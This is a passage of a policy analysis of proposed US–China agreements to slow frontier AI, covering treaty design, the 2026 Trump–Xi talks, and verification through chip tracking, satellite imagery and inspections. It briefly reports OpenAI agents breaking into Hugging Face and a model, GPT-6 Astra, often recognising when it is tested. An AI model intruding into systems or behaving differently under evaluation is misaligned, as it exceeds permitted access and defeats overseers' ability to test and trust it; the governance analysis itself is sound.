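| **What it limits** | Capability, under a shared ceiling that rises until the mid-2030s | Training compute, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| **What stays allowed** | Training and selling models up to the ceiling | Existing models, small training runs and AI for particular uses |
| **Research** | Companies must publish their algorithms | Research towards superintelligence is illegal |
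| **Who enforces it** | Both governments, inspecting each other's data centres | A council of the United States and China, which others may join, and a technical body under it |
| **How it ends** | Superintelligence in 2040, if alignment work succeeds | No date; governments lift the limits when they judge it safe |

A ceiling on capability targets the danger more directly than a limit on compute. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, which is why Scher and colleagues settled for limiting compute. Under Plan A, companies would presumably have to test each model repeatedly during training and stop when it reached the ceiling. Such testing is hard to do with models that, like GPT-6 Astra, can often recognise a test.

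The plans treat research in nearly opposite ways, and each has an obvious weakness. Published algorithms also help anyone with a secret project, and Plan A acknowledges that one breakthrough in its own story would be "a huge gift" to such projects. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted only researchers with security clearances to have advanced AI knowledge, and wanted the US and China to station officials in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly use it to build superintelligence. A Plan A author added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

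MIRI proposes stopping the research itself, which would avoid both problems. But MIRI admits in its draft that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on an entirely new approach to AI.

### How an agreement would end

The MIRI draft would stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. It suggests some signs of this, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus among researchers that the methods work. Governments could easily disagree about whether those conditions had been met, and the eight older treaties that Finke reviewed offer no model for such conditions.

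Finke wants the slowdown to end on a condition that measures the real danger and that companies can't game, but it is hard to think of one. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race. Governments could wait for a period without AI accidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. They could leave the decision to a panel of experts, but the panel might worry about human extinction while one of the governments cared more about unemployment.

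Even a technical test can mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days.

His solution is to sign the agreement first and write the conditions for raising the compute limit later. A new organisation would propose the conditions during the agreement's five-year term. They would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments couldn't agree on the proposal after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

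Finke's rule gives a lot of power to whichever government wants to resume first, because that government only has to refuse both the conditions and the extension. The MIRI draft instead gives power to a government that wants to keep the limits, because raising its thresholds requires both American and Chinese consent. Anyone who fears a permanent freeze more than a new race will therefore prefer Finke's rule to MIRI's.

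A government might also want to leave before the agreement ends. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In his example, a country outside the agreement that has been far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be free to resume before it finishes. The quickest such project so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep the members bound while the outsider caught up.

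Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short for a treaty. About 72% of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites had longer notice periods. START, the American–Soviet nuclear treaty of 1991, required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, because such clauses have caused trouble before. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its departure.

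The reasoning only works if the compute limit is high enough that a newcomer needs a huge new building. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low for that. If 16 H100s need two years to reach it, about 100 can do so in four months, and they would easily fit in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that the right notice period would be shorter if the restricted data centres were small. At MIRI's limit it would be close to zero, so members would have to rely on keeping chips away from outsiders.

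The withdrawal clause also gives the United States and China little protection from each other. If China gave notice, both countries would have four months to prepare. China would already have its data centres and could start a large training run on the day the notice period ended.

### Settling disputes

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how each country would monitor the other but not how the two would decide what to forbid.

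In the essay's example, which comes from Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on *continual learning*, which would let an AI learn new skills on the job. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it because they judge a model's safety before its release, and this kind of model could change afterwards. The dispute reaches the US president and Xi, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

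The essay argues that agreements exist partly to make this kind of confrontation unnecessary, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. Before accepting Plan A, which would let each government shut down much of the other's economy, each would want to know how the two would settle disputes. The essay adds that the lack of a dispute procedure is probably not an oversight, since a procedure that suits Washington will tend not to suit Beijing, and neither will want a third country to have the deciding vote.

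One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure. He thought that even without one, a deal that let both countries see each other's research would be better than the present situation. He may well be right, but this doesn't answer the critic's worry that governments would refuse to sign something so vague.

The MIRI draft offers a partial solution that needs no deciding vote. Larger training runs may use only methods on an approved list, and either Washington or Beijing can veto additions to it. Continual learning would therefore stay forbidden until both governments accepted it, and neither would have to threaten the other to keep the ban. But either government could also block a safe and valuable method for years, for reasons unrelated to safety.

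The draft is less convincing on accusations of cheating. The accused government must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. But the council can order one only by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own secret site. The procedure might work well against a smaller member, but a serious accusation between the two main ones would probably end in an angry phone call, as in Plan A.

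### Inspection and surveillance

The same essay calls Plan A's inspections alarming. In the scenario, people use AI for nearly everything, from running a business to planning an election campaign. Nearly all of that activity passes through monitored data centres, where governments could read it through taps on the optical cables.

Plan A includes some *zero data retention*, under which nobody stores what users ask or what the AI answers. But according to the essay, it limits full protection to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, running relatively weak models. Another 100 million could run with protection that applies only some of the time, and up to 100 billion with none. If the world used all of that capacity, only about a millionth of it would be fully private. The essay also says that nothing in the plan forces either government to respect even these limited protections.

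Alexander answered the wider charge in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares Plan A's chip rules to the American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections, and which nobody thinks have turned the country into a police state. The chip rules wouldn't apply to ordinary laptops and phones, though if world production of these roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or have manufacturers redesign their chips so that they can't train AI. He adds that AI companies already read private conversations. OpenAI staff once debated whether to report a user to the police, months before that person killed eight people in Canada.

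The comparison with medicines works for the rules about who may make, buy and house chips, but not for the cable taps. A pharmacy inspector learns which drugs a patient takes, while someone reading a person's AI conversations could learn almost everything about them. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government would ban open-weight models but drop the duty to publish algorithms, which is meant to spread power. Such a government could drop the privacy rules just as easily.

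Plan A would still work reasonably well, its author concedes, with much wider use of zero data retention and without the ban on open-weight models. He also argues that people would have even less privacy if a few companies raced to superintelligence without a deal. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft similarly, saying that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world.

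How much inspectors need to read depends mainly on what the agreement allows. If existing models are too weak to be dangerous, inspectors only have to check that nobody is training a new one. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slow cables could prevent training without anyone reading a conversation. Plan A can't rely on slow cables once it permits models as capable as the best human experts, because such a model could do dangerous research without further training.

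MIRI's draft would intrude more on researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on banned topics, track their jobs and place auditors at some of their employers. This would affect far fewer people than reading AI conversations would. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, though tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics.

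## Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. They agreed that their governments would keep talking about AI and warn each other of serious incidents. The published accounts of those meetings contain no promise by either side to slow development or admit inspectors, and a deal like Plan A or the MIRI draft would need both.

### What the two presidents agreed

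In May, the two presidents agreed in Beijing to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They seem to have meant calmer relations in general, not what nuclear weapons specialists mean by "strategic stability", which is a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first.

The commitments on AI came in September, when Xi visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China's State Council "in" November.

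Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry kept writing "AI", so China did not quite adopt the term "super intelligence", despite the White House's announcement.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who led the talks, suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The two countries can make emergency plans like these without slowing their AI development.

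The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same with nuclear weapons. They set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree on limits for their long-range missiles until 1972. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

The two governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called it an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

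In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This is the closest any official came to something a slowdown would need, because governments must agree on how to recognise dangerous models before they can limit them. But Bessent didn't suggest that a bad test result should stop anyone from going ahead, and he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

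### The unwritten understanding

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

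The understanding about military AI became public only the next day, in Bessent's interview with CNBC. VOA did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks. Bessent also described it in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then says that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

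Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but has no binding text. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

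Trump went further than his officials after Shenzhen. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. But he set the condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Neither government has explained what the guardrails are.

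It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Did Beijing refuse to slow down?

Several outlets, including the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which cited Bloomberg, reported in September that China had rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown. The claim goes back to a press conference on 14 September, where Guo answered a question about Amodei's first essay. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve no one's interest, and that everyone should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI".

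Guo did not say in these remarks how fast companies should develop AI. Amodei's essay had called for both restraint and keeping advanced chips from China, and The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) presents Guo's remarks mainly as a reaction to what Amodei wrote about China. The word "confrontation" fits the chip controls better than it fits a pause. But Guo did not welcome a slowdown either. Beijing appears to have rejected Amodei's terms without taking a position on the pace of development.

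Trump has described China's position in two incompatible ways. Before the September summit, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress because America was so far ahead, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. The Chinese accounts support neither version. In the foreign ministry's account, quoted in Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent misuse and asked that neither put up barriers against the other.

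### What would move Washington

The administration's main reason not to sign is to keep the American lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after Shenzhen. He claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to remain at the frontier. If that were true, fear of AI would be a reason to go faster. But a lead doesn't protect the United States from systems that its own companies fail to control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the most capable hacking models in the American and British tests were American.

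Trump's worry about lost value is harder to answer. Investors have priced AI companies on the expectation of rapid progress, so a treaty that held capabilities down for years could cause large losses during the term of the president who signed it. The disaster it prevented might have come under a successor or not at all. Letting companies keep selling existing models, as both Plan A and the MIRI draft do, would reduce those losses.

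The industry no longer pushes for a single policy. Amodei and Altman now ask for rules, but Amodei also wants to keep the chip controls, which Beijing most wants Washington to give up. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. An agreement that let China buy more chips in exchange for restraint would therefore please Nvidia and anger some of the people now calling most loudly for a slowdown.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Alexandr Wang's November essay by calling on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Few lawmakers have so far done anything like that. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills on human judgement in the armed forces, introduced in June, have not passed. The House voted by a wide margin in January to restrict remote access to chips, which suggests that members find it much easier to agree on holding China back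 than on restraining American companies.

The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, though the result is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI. Wu Xinbo, head of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. That approach is very personal. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

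Trump has two years left in office. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Beijing would have to consider whether a deal with Trump would hold after he leaves office in January 2029, which is about when the deal in Plan A's story begins.

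The remaining motive is fear of losing control of AI, which Trump doesn't seem to feel strongly. At the summit in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". In Gan's example, a government prefers joint restraint to getting ahead only if it estimates the risk of advancing alone at more than 34%. Nothing Trump has said suggests he thinks the risk is close to that high, though he could change his mind quickly after a serious accident.

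### What would move Beijing

Chinese officials suspect that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official published his own, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. After the November chip rule, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had created. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for relief from chip controls before discussing any limit on training.

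This also affects how to interpret China's friendliness in Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of export controls, because divisions within the administration were producing the latest controls. If so, Beijing has good reason to join an AI dialogue that pleases Trump, whatever it thinks about slowing down, since attending requires little of it.

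China's weakness in chips could make a slowdown attractive to Beijing. Bessent thinks Chinese companies order few H200s because China is building its own chip industry, though he considers the country "probably many years behind". A long limit on training would give that industry time to catch up while American companies couldn't make full use of their better chips. Washington would also recognize this advantage. The MIRI draft would remove much of it by banning the design of better AI chips, which makes the draft a worse offer for Beijing.

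China would also lose less from a slowdown than the United States if its companies do best at applying AI, as its "fast follow" strategy assumes. Factories and hospitals can get a great deal out of existing models. A limit on frontier AI would reduce China's growth later, but it wouldn't stop the applied work Beijing seems to value most now.

The Communist Party's concern for social stability could become Beijing's most important motive for signing. The party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to Vesti. Xi said in September and November that AI must always remain under human control.

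So far, however, Beijing has used this concern to justify rules at home. According to Vesti, China's leaders see domestic control and the international race as separate matters, and are still unwilling to accept outside limits on development. A government that planned to build superintelligence and was confident of controlling it could also say what Xi has said.

### Does the side behind want a deal most?

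The country losing a race would seem to be the keener to call it off. In the version of Gan's example already discussed, a race would leave the United States with 60% of strategic control and China with 40%. A deal can preserve those shares or let China catch up until they are equal. The table gives each country's gain over racing under each deal.

| | America's gain | China's gain |
|---|---|---|
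| **The deal preserves the lead** | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| **The deal lets China catch up** | 1.26 | 1.74 |

The total gain is 3 in both cases, but each country would push for the version that gives it a larger share. The country that is behind wants a deal more than the leader does only if the deal lets it catch up.

History mostly supports this. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once an international authority and inspections were in place. The Soviet Union had no bomb and would have had to accept inspection while the Americans still had theirs. It refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The first treaties limiting long-range missiles came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

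China has behaved similarly. In 2020, when Washington wanted it to join nuclear talks with Russia, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, Fu Cong, said China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Japan is a partial exception. In the Washington Naval Treaty, it accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain, because an open race would have left it worse off. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

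Another objection is that a confident China would see no need for a deal of either kind. It has stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of export controls, and an American pause would let it catch up without conceding anything. In 2026 Xi publicly asked for fewer barriers, which fits this objection better than it fits Trump's claim that China wants to stop America. But governments do hide how much they want a deal, so Xi's silence about one is only weak evidence.

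In his case for moving first, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American work. If he is right, China's record of keeping up is weak evidence of what it could do alone, and Beijing should be less confident than it sounds.

But Beijing's dependence on American work isn't by itself a reason to sign. By Gan's figures, America would still lose its lead in about a year if it halted, so the best outcome for Beijing would be an American slowdown without having to slow down itself. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if Washington can credibly threaten to speed up again. Beijing would then have to choose between a shared limit and a race against a rival with many more chips, and could no longer expect to gain by waiting.

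### When inspection reveals too much

Two governments that both wanted a deal could still fail to agree on inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack that state or bargain harder with it. Often no level of monitoring can show compliance without leaving the state too vulnerable. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

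In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. A ruler in that position has reason to obstruct inspectors even if he has no forbidden weapons left.

Gan's payoffs, which are 2.5 for complying, 1.0 for racing and 3.2 for advancing alone, can be used to estimate roughly when a country would sign and comply. If a country caught cheating ends up in a race and one that escapes notice gets the full 3.2, complying is better than cheating when the chance of being caught is above 32%. Signing is better than racing only if the secrets revealed through inspection reduce the country's payoff by less than 1.5. An agreement is possible if some form of inspection meets both conditions for both countries.

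The United States has more to lose than China from stolen research. In Gan's formula, the lead is inversely proportional to the speed of copying, so if inspections let China copy twice as fast, a six-month American lead in a race would shrink to three months. China would worry more about inspectors learning the location, power supply and defences of its data centres, because some Americans write openly about sabotaging AI projects and could use that information. Each side would also suspect the other's inspectors of looking for government and military work running on the same chips.

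Cold War negotiators found two ways to verify limits without exposing many secrets. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could already count, so verifying it revealed little new. Later, under START, inspectors could visit missile bases and count warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to count chips without reading what they compute.

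That favours simple limits such as a ban on large training runs, which inspectors could enforce mainly by counting chips and checking how they are connected. Enforcing Plan A's ceiling means testing the models themselves, which would reveal far more to inspectors. Plan A partly makes up for this by requiring companies to publish their algorithms, which leaves inspectors fewer secrets to steal, but Washington would then have to give away much of its research lead as soon as the deal began.

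### What START and the Montreal Protocol had

Two of the most successful agreements that advocates of an AI deal can cite are START and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| | START | Montreal Protocol | AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the parties limit** | Missiles, bombers and their warheads | Production and use of certain chemicals | Training compute or capability |
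| **Balance between the main parties** | Roughly equal | A few rich countries made most of the chemicals | United States ahead by about seven months |
| **What a small violation gains** | Little | Modest profits | Possibly a decisive lead |
| **What replaces the thing given up** | The remaining weapons | Substitute chemicals | Existing and specialised AI |

Modest cheating under START would have made little difference to the nuclear balance. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles could not have protected the cheater from retaliation. An AI agreement would lack that margin of safety if a single secret project could produce superintelligence. It would be closer to START if cheating gained only a few months' lead that the other side could make up.

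START also took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that sentence in Shenzhen. This is weak evidence that a treaty will follow, because the leaders of the five main nuclear powers also issued the sentence in January 2022 and no arms treaty came of it.

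The Montreal Protocol was easier to negotiate because its strongest supporter, the United States, expected to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if it acted alone. The American government calculated that fewer of its people would get skin cancer. In Gan's example, a country that holds back alone gets the worst outcome. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell, while an AI company has no equally profitable replacement for its next model.

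China didn't join the Montreal Protocol until 1991. By then the treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and a fund, paid for by richer ones, to help them switch from ozone-depleting chemicals. Parties also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. So Beijing has accepted limits on its industry when others paid part of the cost and staying out was expensive. An AI deal would probably have to offer China chips, but the administration tightened access to them three days before Shenzhen.

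The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also had evidence that no government could dismiss as a rival's trick. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and researchers elsewhere could measure it. American companies hold the best evidence about dangerous AI, and Chinese officials can't examine it. Washington could use the incident channel to show Beijing how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a convincing account would need details that the company and the intelligence agencies would rather keep secret.

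## How cheating would be detected

A country that had promised to slow its AI developers could cheat in three ways. It could run an undeclared data centre, train a forbidden model in a data centre that inspectors already visit, or let its researchers keep working on banned methods. An undeclared data centre is probably the easiest to find, because it needs chips, electricity and a building. Forbidden training in a declared data centre needs only different software, and some research needs little more than a few people and a few chips.

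Governments can look for some signs of cheating without the other country's help, for example by satellite or by spying. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this unilateral verification in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think it can show broadly what a country is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are calculating. For that, they suggest cooperative verification, in which a country helps to show that it is complying.

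### Counting the chips

Every advanced chip starts in one of a few factories. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, and notes that these companies know a great deal about the designs they manufacture. Inspectors could count the chips leaving a factory and check that the same number arrived at licensed data centres. They could also take a few chips apart to see whether they were more powerful than the maker claimed. This would give the two governments fairly good control over new chips, as long as American inspectors could enter SMIC's factories and Chinese inspectors could enter TSMC's.

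Part of such a system already exists. According to Astral Codex Ten, American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to identify their customers much as banks do, and to show that those customers identify their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify that the chips are physically secure against theft.

Older chips are harder to find because inspectors have to start from sales records, which don't show who ended up with a smuggled chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median estimate is right, they missed more than half of the smuggled compute.

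This is a harsh test, because no inspector counted the chips on arrival, and intelligence agencies may know of shipments that never reached a court. Under an agreement, China would also have to declare the smuggled chips, but American inspectors would have no complete list to check the declaration against. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and China could understate its stock by much of that without contradicting the evidence.

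### The chips that nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal begins in 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents. The untracked 1.5% would amount to 3 million H100-equivalents if those chips were of average power. But in a version of the scenario where a government cheats, the covert effort has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's compute.

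Both figures can be right if most of the missing chips are not in the covert project. Some will have broken or been lost in warehouses, and others will belong to small companies unconnected to it. A cheating government would have to divert chips before the deal or gather them afterwards without attracting attention, and might well end up with only a sixth of the chips the inspectors had missed. The missing chips may also be older and weaker than average, in which case they would make up less than 1.5% of the world's compute.

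Both explanations are possible, but neither puts a firm upper limit on the covert project's size. In *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, the AI Futures Project expects such a project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, even if the government prepared the diversion competently. If the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, a leading company must have had around 15 million. The table uses that figure to show how much depends on the share that stays hidden.

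| Share of world compute in the covert project | H100-equivalents | Compared with a leading company before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 75 times less |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 30 times less |
| 1.5% | 3,000,000 | 5 times less |

The AI Futures Project treats 0.1% as the optimistic end of its range for the world's unmonitored compute. At the other extreme, a government that somehow gathered every missing chip would have a fifth of a leading company's compute, enough to make it a serious competitor. Plan A's safety therefore depends less on the 98.5% than on how the remaining 1.5% is distributed, which is much harder to estimate.

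Heavily used chips may wear out in about five years, and a covert project would struggle to replace its hidden stock if inspectors were in the factories. This helps most if the agreement lasts that long.

### Looking for the building

Half a million chips use a lot of electricity. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 500,000 chips would need 750 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents might need only a few hundred megawatts, but that is still as much as a very large industrial site uses.

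The local grid operator would notice such a load, but a cheating government could tell it to keep quiet. Foreign analysts would therefore have to look for the equipment that large amounts of power require. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how well this works with commercial images, in case studies of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus.

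The first site is in Ajman, where Khazna Data Centers was building a 100 MW data centre. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the data centre by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for its first phase. A government that used satellites this way could quickly catch a rival exaggerating or understating its progress on a known site.

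Images of Ajman from May 2024 show two cleared construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. But an analyst at the time would have had little reason to think the yards were for a data centre.

At Colossus, the images showed three electrical substations, rows of gas turbines and two kinds of cooling equipment. Epoch AI can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, and it put Colossus between 200 and 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW lies within that range. The estimate is precise enough to tell a large site from a small one but far too rough for counting chips.

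In April 2025, photographs of Colossus taken from an aeroplane showed 35 turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15. xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints. The Federation argues that a satellite could have provided the same evidence. However, the turbines stood outdoors, and analysts could compare their count with the number permitted.

Both case studies examine data centres whose locations were already known. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look generic and their power may come from a plant elsewhere. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may be in ordinary commercial buildings, and satellite images can't show the chips inside a building of any size. Thermal images may do better. In March 2026, one company launched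 a satellite that can distinguish warm and cool areas 3.5 metres across, but the study leaves it to later research to test what such images reveal about data centres.

Satellites are most useful once analysts have a lead from another source about where to look. They can also discourage a government from building a giant secret site in the open, since analysts can go back through years of images after a tip.

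### People who might talk

A covert project needs engineers, electricians and guards as well as researchers, and any of them might tell someone. Scher suggests paying people who report a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money would not be enough for someone in a state that punishes disloyalty harshly, so Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

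Even if it offered asylum, the United States would probably find it harder to get information from whistleblowers in China than in a democracy. An American engineer who learned of a secret project could call a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would risk a charge of espionage. Beijing might therefore learn more about American cheating from news reports than Washington would learn about Chinese cheating from a well-funded whistleblower programme.

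Intelligence agencies can also watch for unusual payments, chip rentals or hiring. If several well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote city, for instance, a foreign agency would have reason to investigate. Arms control treaties since SALT I have allowed each side to monitor the other in this way and forbidden either to interfere. But Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave a large physical trace, and research needs relatively few of them.

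An agreement could let inspectors follow up a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, perhaps partly because a government that does so and finds nothing embarrasses itself and reveals something about its sources. An AI agreement might need routine visits to places where cheating is unlikely, so that a visit to a suspicious one would attract less attention.

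The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered before 2040. It is more confident of this if lie detectors improve enough for inspectors to rely on them when questioning officials. Scientists have not yet established that polygraph tests are a reliable way to screen people, although the CIA requires them of all its staff.

Combining several methods should help. If sales records, searches for buildings and human sources each had a 50% chance of exposing a covert project, and they failed independently, the project would escape all three one time in eight. But they would not be fully independent. A capable government would plan its purchases, sites and recruitment together, so whatever defeated one method would often weaken the others.

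Either government could also mistakenly conclude that the other is running a secret AI project. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and Iraq could not prove otherwise. A country accused of hiding a data centre would face the same problem, because no number of failed searches would prove that the data centre doesn't exist.

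### What runs in a declared data centre

Once inspectors have located a data centre, they still have to check that the computations its owner reports took place and were allowed, and that its chips did nothing else in the meantime. From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules about these computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. They also assume that militaries and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. If these assumptions are too pessimistic,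 verification should be easier than they expect.

Their proposal has two parts. Every large data centre would contain simple equipment for recording evidence, and both governments would help to build and check a separate facility that could analyse the evidence without revealing it. Several groups are now working out the details. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, explain how to record the evidence, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds a way to check it by repeating some of the work. Roughly, the procedure would be:

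1. Inspectors fit a *network tap*, a device that copies traffic, to every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
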